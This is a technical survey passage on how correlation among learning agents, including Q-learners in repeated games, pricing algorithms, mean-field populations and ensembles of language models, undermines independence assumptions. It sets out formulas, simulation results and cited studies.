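| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 99% |

The correlation behind this result is easy to overlook. For g = 1.8, the total correlation between the two actions is only 0.006 bits. The opponent cooperates in 95% of the rounds in which the learner cooperates and in 84% of those in which it defects. A modeller who knew that each learner cooperates 94% of the time and assumed independence would calculate the average payoff correctly, at 3.51. But the modeller would also calculate a reward of 3.70 for defection and 3.50 for cooperation, and would conclude that the learners were about to switch to defection. Running the model to the end of learning, the modeller would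 predict 5% cooperation, all of it from experiments, and an average payoff of 2.08.

### Simulations and unequal starts

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated the original learners with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Every estimate started above the highest value the learners could achieve in play. Joint defection was the main outcome only when g was low. When g was high, the learners mostly cooperated, with irregular but recurrent phases of defection. The formula for τ closely matched the share of time the simulated learners preferred cooperation during the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds.

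This agreement matters because the mathematical result assumes part of what it has to explain. Two learners with the same starting estimates follow the same deterministic equations, so they stay synchronised whatever the game. If they start differently, the equations are chaotic, so almost identical starting points lead to completely different paths. Banchio and Mantegazza could not solve this case analytically, but in a numerical solution both learners' estimates of the two actions were almost equal more than 90% of the time. If the estimates stay near a common level, the two actions must earn about the same, which again requires a gap of about (2 − g)/g. But the evidence that separate learners synchronise comes from simulations, not from a proof.

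Learners also may not reach a cooperative outcome even when one exists. Conjeaud (2023), in *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, drew the starting estimates at random and varied g and both learners' exploration rates. Cooperation was absent above the theoretical threshold, as expected. But below g = 1.4, Conjeaud detected no coupling at any exploration rate, although the formula allows it. The detection method may have missed some cases, but coupling must have been very rare. At high g, nearly all runs reached coupling for most exploration rates that allow it. Coupling was less likely when the two learners explored at very different rates.

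The limit also leaves out rare events. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, keeps the learning rate fixed and lets the exploration rate ε go to zero. In that limit, ε-greedy learners without memory end up defecting. Once both have learned that cooperating alone yields g, a learner that tries cooperation by itself gets g again and its estimate doesn't change. They can leave joint defection only if both experiment in the same round, which has a probability of order ε². A single experiment, with a probability of order ε, can start to undermine joint cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza instead fix ε and make the updates small, so the two results do not contradict each other. At very low exploration rates, however, coupling may last a long time without being permanent.

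Dolgopolov's result also depends on how the learners explore. Under the exponential choice rule, they experiment more often with actions that look nearly as good as the best one. As β grows, the long-run outcome can then be cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. For g = 1.8, Dolgopolov's condition gives cooperation at a learning rate of 0.1 and defection at 0.01.

### Learning about both actions at the same rate

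The stale estimates arise because a learner updates its estimate for its preferred action far more often than its estimate for the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner avoids the trap if it updates all its estimates at the same rate. In any game where one action is always best, such a learner comes to prefer it, whatever learning rules its opponents use.

One way to equalise the rates is to update the unplayed action too, with the reward it would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. When Alice and Bob cooperate, each then credits cooperation with 3.6 and defection with 3.8. When both defect, each credits defection with 2 and cooperation with 1.8. Both estimates now average over the same rounds, so a equals b and defection is always ahead by 2 − g. The learners' estimates can still be perfectly correlated, but this no longer affects which action they prefer, so a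 model that assumes independence predicts the right actions even though the assumption is false.

This matters for companies that let software set their prices. Researchers call it algorithmic collusion when such programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the companies. Banchio and Mantegazza give an example in which two firms can each charge 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing, so the low price is always at least as good and the firms ought to compete. Q-learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged can settle on either price, depending on their starting estimates. If they update their estimates for both prices, they always settle on the low one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found the same contrast in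 simulations with 100 possible prices.

Learners can become coupled even when they choose different actions. In another simulation by Banchio and Mantegazza, two advertisers learned which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was always best, and more than half of the 50 runs ended with both advertisers doing so. In 18 runs, however, each advertiser avoided the keyword most valuable to its rival, which raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the advertisers' experiments with other bids sometimes broke up this arrangement, and outdated estimates led both back to it.

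Counterfactual updates require information that a firm may not have, such as its rival's price or how demand would have responded. In an auction, the auctioneer can supply this information. Banchio and Mantegazza note that Google's auctions for display advertising report the minimum bid that would have won, so a bidder can work out what it would have earned with other bids.

### Changing prices at the same time

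"Synchronous" has two meanings in the literature. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call a learner synchronous if it updates the estimates of all its actions together. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), the word means that two firms change their prices at the same moment. Updating all estimates together prevents coupling, while changing prices together supports it.

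Models of repeated games usually have both players move at the same time, but real shops change prices at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues model two firms that update their prices at random times. Whenever one firm updates, the other does too with probability q. At q = 1 they always update together, and at q = 0 they update independently. The firms sell similar but not identical products and choose among 20 prices. A collusion index measures their profits, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the level that maximises their joint profit.

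For Q-learners without memory, the index fell as updates became less synchronised, and at q = 0 it was about as low as under competition. (At very high exploration rates the index rose again, but only because firms that pick prices at random often pick high ones.) Without synchronised updates, when both firms charge a low price and one returns to the high price, its rival's price stays low for a while, so the high price earns little and the firm corrects its outdated estimate. With synchronised updates, both firms return to the high price together and never learn how badly it does against a low one.

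Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the timing of updates partway through a run. Two learners, each choosing between a high and a low price, first made 100,000 synchronised updates, during which they alternated between cooperation and defection. After they switched to independent clocks, their estimates declined and they eventually charged the low price most of the time. The game and the learning rule stayed the same, so the change in timing must have caused the fall in cooperation. The timing of updates can therefore determine whether the independence assumption predicts the right price.

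### Cooperation that rests on memory

Learners that remember the previous round can learn to punish defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies Q-learners that keep separate estimates for each combination of the two players' last actions. It proves that such learners can move from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things.

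If Alice defects against Bob while both play Pavlov, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. For g = 1.8, Alice gains 0.2 by defecting and loses 1.6 in the next round, so defecting is unprofitable if her discount factor is above 0.125. Cooperation is then part of an equilibrium, whereas learners under spontaneous coupling cooperate because they misjudge what defection would earn.

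The proof requires sufficiently optimistic starting estimates, a small learning rate and little exploration. While both learners defect, their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards its true value, until cooperating after joint defection looks better. They then alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. This lowers their estimate of the value of defecting after joint cooperation, and eventually they cooperate in that situation too.

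Bertrand and colleagues use self-play, in which both players draw their actions from a shared table of estimates. Their estimates are therefore identical, and unless one of them is experimenting, a learner never defects while its opponent cooperates. The proof shows how synchronised learners reach a cooperative equilibrium, but not whether separate learners would synchronise. The correlation also differs in form from that in spontaneous coupling. The previous round is a shared cause of the two actions, which are independent given that round and the estimates.

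Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give each learner its own table of estimates and let both explore at a constant rate forever. The learners keep moving between strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer study how much time they spend in each. They reason that a pair leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which is most likely where the estimates are closest together. They therefore compare the smallest gap between estimates under Pavlov with the smallest gap under permanent defection. For payoffs equivalent to g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of 0.1, this rule predicts that Pavlov is more stable if the discount factor exceeds 0.31.

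They tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten different starts for each and 200 million rounds per run. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the learners would both defect most of the time, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would both cooperate at least half the time. Near the predicted boundary, one learner often cooperated while the other defected. The stability rule therefore predicts when permanent defection breaks down better than it predicts what replaces it.

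Memory can also make cooperation less dependent on timing. Conjeaud and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with learners that observe their rival's price. When the learners saw the current price, profits stayed high even if they updated at independent times, and they typically answered a price cut with their own cut before both returned to high prices. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, collusion required closely synchronised updates.

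### Experiments that coincide

Under spontaneous coupling, the learners experiment independently and only their estimates are correlated. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) describe a case in which the experiments coincide. The firms in their model use the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which tries the action with the highest plausible reward given the data so far. The algorithm makes no random choices, so two firms with similar data tend to test the same price at the same time.

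The effect again comes from the conditional payoffs. A firm that tests a high price mostly does so while its rival is testing one too, so the high price appears more profitable than it would be if only one firm charged it. Each firm analyses its sales as if it were alone in the market and attributes the result to its own price. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that their own learners make this kind of error without correlated experiments. So even when experiments are independent, the rewards of each action can still depend on what the opponent tends to do at the same time.

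### Is such collusion an artefact?

Critics argue that these results reflect badly designed learners rather than a real danger of collusion. Calvano and colleagues, whose simulations of Q-learners with memory started much of this debate, call collusion without memory "spurious" because learners that cannot observe their rivals cannot punish them. Abada and Lambin attribute even apparent punishments to a lack of exploration. Conjeaud and colleagues, who survey the debate, report that other researchers found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude, and that Q-learners did not collude when used in a different environment from the one they had learned in.

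Much of this criticism is correct for learners without memory. Their cooperation disappears if they explore enough, update all their estimates equally, or change prices at different times. Many retail markets meet the last condition without anybody intending it, but in repeated auctions all bidders act at the same moment.

Firms would not necessarily choose better learners. Conjeaud studies a game in which two designers each choose an exploration rate and then receive their learner's long-run payoff. Exploring a little more than the opponent is profitable as long as the learners stay coupled, because the designer's learner then defects more often against a cooperator. Exploring too much destroys the coupling and lowers both designers' payoffs. Conjeaud proves that for every g above 1, all Nash equilibria of this game allow some cooperation. But the designers can choose only the exploration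 rate, and a designer who could also switch to counterfactual updates would have more ways to deviate.

The criticism is weaker for learners with memory. Meylahn and Schäfer find cooperation even though their learners never stop exploring, which answers the objection that cooperation depends on exploration fading. They add that this is not yet evidence of collusion, which would also require showing that firms have an incentive to use such algorithms. Bertrand and colleagues observe similar cooperation when neural networks replace the table of estimates, though still in self-play.

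Data from real markets cannot show which mechanism is at work. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if several competitors used them. Either coupled estimates or learned punishments could explain this. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to intervene, for example by forcing a single price cut and watching the response. A learner with a punishment strategy responds to the cut itself, whereas a learner without memory responds only through the cut's effect on its own rewards and therefore on its estimates.

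## Shared causes that no population size removes

Learners who play each other become correlated because each one's actions affect the other's rewards. Learners who never meet can be just as strongly correlated if the same event affects all of them, such as a storm or a fault in software they all use. When everybody interacts with everybody, the correlation caused by interaction usually weakens as the population grows, but the correlation caused by shared events does not.

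### A shock that reaches everyone

Carmona and Laurière illustrate such common noise with a network of computers, each protected or unprotected and infected or healthy. Whether a computer becomes infected depends partly on chance that affects it alone, but all the computers face attacks of the same intensity.

Suppose the intensity is high or low with equal probability, and a computer's chance of infection is 40% when it is high and 10% when it is low. To a modeller who does not know the intensity, each computer has a 25% chance of infection. If the modeller treats infections as independent, the model predicts that between 24% and 26% of 10,000 computers will be infected in nearly every run. The actual share is almost always close to 40% or 10%. Adding more computers narrows the predicted range around 25% but does not correct this error.

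In Carmona and Laurière's example, the cost rises in proportion to the infected share, so the product distribution gives the right average cost. It gives the wrong average if the cost has a threshold. A support team that can handle infections on up to 30% of the computers is overwhelmed half the time, but the product distribution gives this a probability close to zero. The error can also spread to the marginals. If new infections are proportional to the infected share times the healthy share, the product distribution uses 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 for the next round. The infected share is actually 0.4 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the true value is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.165.

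Q-learners carry such shocks forward in their estimates. Suppose each learner plays action A with a fixed probability x, and the reward for A contains a shock that is new in every round but the same for all learners. If v is the variance of this shock, the covariance between two learners' estimates of A settles at

α x v / (2 − α x).

The probability x appears because a shock affects both learners' estimates only if both play A in that round. With α = 0.1, x = 1/2 and a reward variance of 1, half of which comes from the shock, the estimates of two learners have a correlation of 0.24. The standard deviation is 0.23 for a single learner's estimate and still 0.11 for the average over a million learners.

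### Mixtures of products

By de Finetti's theorem, if the agents in an infinite population are interchangeable (exchangeable), their joint distribution is a mixture of products. This means that once the value of some hidden variable is known, all agents act independently with the same probabilities. In the example, the hidden variable is the attack intensity. The theorem can fail for finite populations, as *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) notes. The pair that always mismatches is exchangeable, but two independent draws from the same distribution mismatch at most half the time. The theorem still holds approximately for a few agents out of many. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) cites a bound by Diaconis and Freedman for n agents with c possible actions each. For any event that involves only k of the agents, a mixture of products gives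 the probability to within 2ck/n. For two agents out of 1,000 with two actions each, that is 0.8 percentage points.

The same paper argues that the natural choice for the hidden variable is the mean field itself, the distribution of actions across the population. Exchangeability therefore justifies a random mean field. A single product distribution also requires that the mean field not be random.

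The hidden variable can arise within the population. In the matching game with β = 4, it is the chance imbalance of the first few rounds, and the long-run distribution is a mixture of two product distributions, one for each convention. *Conditional propagation of chaos for systems of particles with polynomial interactions* (2026) proves that common noise can also arise continuously from the agents' own interactions. For example, suppose all agents respond to the sum of N independent random contributions, divided by √N instead of N. Each contribution becomes negligible as N grows, but the variance of this scaled sum does not shrink, so all agents still respond to the same random total.

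### A mean field for each history of shocks

The fix is to condition the mean field on the common shocks so far, as Carmona and Laurière do. In the computer example, the mean field consists of the shares of computers in each of the four combinations of protection and infection. The next shares depend on the current shares, the current policy and the new shock. Randomness specific to each computer averages out, but the common shock still affects the result.

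The corresponding convergence result is conditional propagation of chaos. It compares each agent with a copy, as in the earlier coupling argument, but the copies are independent only given the common shocks. Carmona and Laurière state that for a fixed policy and round, each agent's state converges to that of its copy as the population grows, if the next state depends continuously on the agent's current state and on the population. *Backward–forward interacting systems with probability-valued strategies and common noise* (2026) proves a similar result for agents whose strategies are probability distributions, as policies are here, but only over a short enough period.

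To make a forecast before the shocks occur, a modeller has to calculate the outcome for each possible history and then average the outcomes. Averaging the mean fields first would produce the 25% forecast again. With two attack intensities and 20 rounds, there are about a million histories. Carmona and Laurière avoid listing them by treating the current mean field as the state of a single decision problem, in which the common noise is the only source of chance. A planner then needs only the current mean field to choose the next policy.

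The planner can also introduce common noise. Reinforcement learning agents often act at random to explore. The effects average out in a large population if each computer randomises separately, but not if the planner randomly picks one policy and sends it to every computer. Carmona and Laurière therefore include the planner's random choices among the shared variables on which the mean field depends. Public signals that agents use to coordinate have the same mathematical form.

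### A shared state that the agents can change

In this example, attack intensity is drawn afresh each round, and the computers cannot influence it. Many shared causes, such as road congestion, depend on their own past and on what the population does. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2023) extends the approximation to such cases. Each of its N agents has a local state, and all observe one global state. The next global state may depend on the current one and on the distribution of the population's states and actions.

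The usual proof fails when there is a global state. Normally, the share of agents in a given local state is an average of N indicators that are independent given the previous round, so its random variation shrinks as N grows. If each indicator also records the value of the global state, all N contain the same random factor and the law of large numbers no longer applies. Mondal and colleagues instead fix a sequence of global states, along which the infinite population evolves deterministically. They then replace the finite population with the infinite one round by round and add up the errors.

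If X is the number of local states and U the number of actions, the best achievable value in the finite system differs from the best mean-field value by at most a constant times

(√X + √U) / √N.

The number of global states does not appear, because the averaging is still over N agents for each sequence of global states. If rewards and transitions do not depend on the other agents' actions, the term √U also drops out.

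The result needs a particular structure. Given all current states and actions, the next local states and the next global state must be independent of each other. The agents must be interchangeable and use the same policy. Rewards, transitions and policies must respond smoothly to the population. The discount factor γ must also be small enough to outweigh errors that can grow exponentially over time:

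γ × [1 + 2 L_P + L_Q (1 + L_P)] < 1,

where L_P measures how strongly an agent's transitions respond to the population, and L_Q how strongly its policy does. If both are 0.1, γ has to be below 0.76, which gives little weight to rewards more than a few rounds ahead.

Mondal and colleagues bound the difference in average value, but the finite and infinite systems may still go through different global states in any one run. Their theorem also does not directly cover agents that learn as they go. A Q-learner's estimates would have to be part of its local state, and because those estimates can take a continuum of values, the local state space X would be infinite.

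### How many independent agents a population is worth

Suppose that each of N agents plays A with probability p, and any two of their choices have the correlation ρ. Each choice has the variance p(1 − p), and each pair has the covariance ρ p(1 − p). The earlier formula for the variance of an average over exchangeable agents then gives

variance of the share playing A = p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

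For M independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents,

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ. The correlation between infections is 0.12, so even a very large network fluctuates as much as about eight independent computers would.

| Correlation | Effective number for N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
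| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.591 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If learners are correlated only because they interact weakly, the correlation ρ shrinks along with 1/N, and the effective number of independent learners keeps growing with the population. A common cause keeps ρ fixed as N grows, which limits the effective number however large the population becomes.

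The effective number describes only the variance. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple mechanism that produces any correlation ρ: with probability ρ all agents share one outcome, and otherwise they are independent. Under this mechanism, all the computers would share one outcome 12% of the time. The marginal, the correlation and the effective number would not change. But the infected share would exceed 30% only 3% of the time, when every computer is infected, compared with 50% of the time under the two attack intensities. A modeller who cares about thresholds therefore needs to know the distribution of the shared cause as well as ρ.

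### Thirty answers worth one or two

People often ask several language models the same question, or ask one model several times, and then average the answers or take a vote. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the error of an average of N answers would shrink as 1/√N. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions, before the models exchanged any messages, and measured errors in powers of ten.

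Each answer's error has three parts: the model's overall bias, its average error on the particular question, and the deviation of the single answer. Averaging N answers from one model divides the variance of the third part by N and leaves the other two unchanged. In the typical model, the question-specific part made up 90.6% of the variance, so two answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.906 across questions. Averaging 30 such answers reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.10 independent ones. Answers from different models have a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

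Teams of 30 copies of a model reduced a single answer's error by a median of 1.7%. Answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

Once the question and the run are fixed, the deviations of two copies are practically uncorrelated, so the copies are conditionally independent, like the computers once the attack intensity is known. Knowing the shared variable helps less here, because a modeller who knows the question still doesn't know how far the model's average answer is from the truth.

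The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. The correlations also do not identify a cause. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only a median 17% of the question-specific part. Errors in the answer key were not the main source either.

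### Hard questions and shared flaws

Two models can fail together because a question is hard for everyone, or because they share a flaw. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, separate these explanations using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player in their version follows one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Language models read a transcript of the opening rounds and infer every player's convention. Three copies of a model act as observers of the same teammate, so a team has a backup unless all three are wrong.

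For the four Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Beaumaster and Schrater then fitted a model in which errors depend only on how hard a teammate is to read and how accurate the language model is. In the fitted model, shared difficulty alone produces joint failures at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. The last column of the table gives the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate predicted from shared difficulty.

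| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Actual rate relative to shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 16.2% | 0.9% | 1.66 |
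| Different Claude models | 26% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.02 |

Flaws specific to one model matter more in more accurate models. Accuracy can improve without adding much backup. If three observers each misread 11% of teammates, all three fail 0.13% of the time when their errors are independent, but 11% of the time when they always misread the same teammates. Opus 5.5 is close to the second case. On teammates who had received a hint, it was wrong 11% of the time, and all three copies were wrong 9% of the time.

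"Difficulty" in this analysis means whatever makes all the tested models fail, which can include a bias they share. When a teammate had received no hint, most answers named the convention that the prompt listed first. After Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions, the models mostly kept choosing the same label. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a related problem. Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduces or even reverses the apparent excess agreement between models in its data, but the estimated difficulty depends on which models are in the sample. Whether a shared error is attributed to a hard question or a common flaw therefore depends partly on which models are compared.

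Human errors are also correlated. In three datasets that Beaumaster and Schrater examined, three human readers were all wrong 39, 2.7 and 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Correlated errors can help or hurt a team, depending on how many errors it takes for the team to fail. Suppose two observers are each wrong 20% of the time. If the team fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If a single error is enough, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

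Researchers can also introduce a common cause by accident. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable correlation between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was a separate draw. The errors became correlated when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. This cause is easy to remove, unlike the difficulty of a question.

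### What mixing models gains

Using different models helps with flaws that only one of them has. In the Hanabi test, the team of different Claude models failed together less often than three copies of any single model, and about as often as shared difficulty predicts. On teammates with a hint, all members of the mixed team failed together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed team's members were less accurate on average. But if their failures were independent, they would all fail together only 0.5% of the time.

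On the Fermi problems, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had a 6.6% lower error than the average of five teams that each used only one of the models, but it was not reliably better than the team that used only the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of up to five models, and none beat the team that used only the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the average accuracy of the members predicted the team's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors barely predicted it. Adding a weaker model for variety usually reduced accuracy more than the variety improved it.

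Majority voting can also fail when models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting often failed to correct the mistake. A tempting wrong option can mislead otherwise unrelated models, so this agreement is not evidence of a flaw in their design.

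### Many reports from one source

Agents can also share a source of information. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had language-model agents report on synthetic documents, then combined the reports as if they were independent of each other. With one report, 94% of the uncertainty intervals contained the true value. With 32 reports on the same evidence, only 26% did, because the extra reports narrowed the intervals without adding evidence. When Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of independent sources to 16, the problem disappeared.

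More reports on one source can still help because each may correct another's reading errors. But those errors had a correlation of 0.719, so further reports soon add little. The formula for the effective number is exact in Bara's model with normally distributed errors.

A modeller generally cannot tell from the reports alone whether they come from one source or several. Bara tested a method that counts sources by grouping similar reports. The estimated number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the reports presented the evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of sources changed fourfold. To correct for shared evidence, a modeller therefore needs a record of where each agent's information came from.

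## Learners that see only part of the population

A learner in the population has to choose its next action from what it can see, which may be every other agent, a few neighbours or only its own rewards. A restricted view hurts the learner most when the learner could not have predicted what it misses.

### What an independent learner averages

An independent learner keeps one estimate per action and ignores the other learners' actions. A joint-action learner records those actions too, so it can keep a separate estimate for every combination. Claus and Boutilier studied both kinds in 1998, and Yongacoglu and colleagues cite their work among several small studies in which single-agent algorithms had mixed success in groups. The usual explanation, given in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018), is that the environment keeps changing because the others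 are learning too, so convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer apply.

An independent learner estimates the value of an action by averaging over the rounds in which it took that action, so the estimate includes the effect of whatever the others tended to do in those rounds. The learner therefore does not assume that its actions are uncorrelated with everyone else's. This is why Alice and Bob, the coupled learners in the prisoner's dilemma, find cooperation as good as defection. A joint-action learner would compare the two actions separately for each of the opponent's choices and find defection better both times. Two such learners would defect and earn less, so Alice and Bob are better off not recording each other's actions.

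### Replacing the neighbours with their mean action

A joint-action learner's table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 neighbours and two actions, it has about two million entries for each state of the environment. Yang and colleagues shrink it in two steps. They first write the value of a joint action as an average over pairs:

Q(a, a₁, …, a_n) = (1/n) Σ_k Q(a, a_k),

where a is the learner's own action and a_k is the action of neighbour k. (The values also depend on the state of the environment, which the formula omits.)

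They then replace each neighbour's action with the mean action ā. For this they write an action as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, so ā lists the share of neighbours taking each action. If three of four neighbours play A and one plays B, ā is (0.75, 0.25). With δ_k for the difference between a_k and ā, a Taylor expansion gives

(1/n) Σ_k Q(a, a_k) = Q(a, ā) + (1/2n) Σ_k δ_k · H_k · δ_k,

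where H_k contains the second derivatives of Q at a point between ā and a_k. There is no first-order term because the differences sum to zero. Yang and colleagues drop the remainder and keep Q(a, ā). With 20 neighbours and two actions, that leaves 42 entries instead of two million.

The remainders of similar neighbours need not cancel, despite the argument that they tend to. Suppose Q depends on a neighbour's action through x², where x is 1 for A and 0 for B. If half the neighbours play A, the average of x² is 0.5 but the square of the average x is 0.25, however many neighbours there are.

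This error comes only from the choice of curve. Since x is always 0 or 1, we can replace x² with x, which makes the remainder exactly zero. The same approach works for any number of discrete actions, because a linear function can take any set of values at the vectors that represent them. So once the value is an average over pairs, replacing the neighbours with their mean adds no error, and the pairwise split is the only approximation. With continuous actions, such as prices, the remainder would matter.

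The mean action ā in this method is the share of neighbours who played each action in a round, so learning the values does not require the neighbours to be independent. With a single neighbour, ā is that neighbour's action, and the learner is a joint-action learner. The learner has to guess ā only when choosing its own action, because it does not yet know what the others will do. Yang and colleagues use the previous mean action as the guess, which is always right for a settled matching pair.

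Yang and colleagues prove that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, but only under an assumption about every game that the learners' estimates define during training. In each one, the equilibrium must be either the best outcome for everybody or a saddle point, where no agent loses if the others deviate. The battle of the sexes violates this assumption because its players prefer different outcomes and each loses if the other deviates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and report that learning converged in practice without it.

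### A joint action that pairs cannot find

*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) shows a drawback that the pairwise split can have. In its model of a company, each worker chooses "self", "group" or "balance". One part of a worker's reward depends on its own choice, and another part depends on how many workers in the whole company chose each action.

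Four workers form a ring, each linked to two others. If the group reward is calculated separately for each linked pair, the best joint actions are (self, group, group, group) and (group, self, self, group), each worth 12. If the group reward covers all four workers, the best joint action is (self, balance, group, group), worth 13. A variant in which each worker responds to the mean action of its neighbours has an equilibrium worth 12.

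The loss can be much larger in bigger companies. He and colleagues trained learners on five networks, with each learner tracking only the mean action of its neighbours. The table gives the value the learners reached as a share of the optimum.

| Network | 27 workers | 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 100% | 100% |
| Lattice | 89% | 79% |
| Circle | 85% | 84% |
| Star | 55% | 51% |
| Tree | 51% | 50% |

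The rewards always depend on the whole company, and the network determines only whose actions a learner takes into account. When everyone is linked, multiplying the mean action by the number of workers gives the full counts, so averaging loses no information. The losses on the other networks come from leaving workers out, and are largest on stars and trees, where many neighbourhoods contain only two workers.

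As an alternative, He and colleagues let learners track how many workers in the whole company choose each action. The other 99 workers in a company of 100 can produce about 10^47 joint actions, but only 5,050 sets of counts. These learners reached the optimum on every network, although the mean-action learners needed 43% fewer training episodes on average.

This method reintroduces the independence assumption in the learner's own calculations. The learner cannot see the counts, so it estimates each colleague's policy from noisy observations, then calculates the probability of each set of counts by adding one colleague at a time and multiplying the probabilities. This is correct only if the colleagues act independently given what the learner knows. If all 99 colleagues based their action on the same fair coin flip, hidden from the learner, it would expect about 50 of them to choose one action,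 give or take 5, when the true number would always be 0 or 99.

### When the learner can calculate what it cannot see

A learner loses nothing by not seeing a quantity it can work out. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck and colleagues, 2024) applies this fact to large groups of agents that share one objective and one policy.

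Suppose a designer has found the best policy for agents that see the mean field. In an infinite population without common noise, the starting distribution and the policy determine the mean field's entire path, so the designer can calculate it in advance and insert the mean field for round t into the policy for round t. The resulting policy depends only on the round and the agent's own observation, and it earns exactly as much as the original.

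For finite populations, Cui and colleagues extend approximation theorems by Mondal and others to agents with a partial view. As the population grows, the calculated policy comes arbitrarily close to the best one available to agents with that view. The theorem requires smooth responses to the population, agents with a clock, and a designer who knows the starting distribution.

The matching population with β = 4 shows when such a calculation works. If each learner starts on A with probability 60%, the expected share playing A rises from 60% to 69%, 82% and 93% over the next three rounds. Among a million learners, the actual shares hardly differ from these, so a learner who calculates them from the round number knows almost as much as one who sees everybody. Among 20 learners, B has the initial majority in about 13% of runs, and the calculation then favors the wrong action.

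When the population starts evenly split, the calculation fails at any population size because chance decides which action wins. A learner that can see which action wins can earn 0.98 per round, while one that relies on the calculation has to guess and earns 0.5. Cui and colleagues mention a related case in which the rules change abruptly at an even split, so a finite population is subject to both sets of rules at random, while an infinite population is subject to only one set.

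Common noise also makes the path random at any population size, and their theory does not cover it. Even when the path is random, a learner with memory may not need to see the population. Once a convention has formed, the learner can tell which one it is from a few of its own rewards.

### Four views of the same game

Yongacoglu and colleagues compare four levels of observation in one model with a finite number of players. Each player has a local state, and its costs and next state depend on its own state and action and on the mean field, here the share of players in each state. They assume that the other players keep fixed policies that depend only on their current observations, and ask when a learner faces a Markov decision process, in which its current observation contains everything relevant from the past. Otherwise the problem is partially observed, and remembering earlier observations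 can help.

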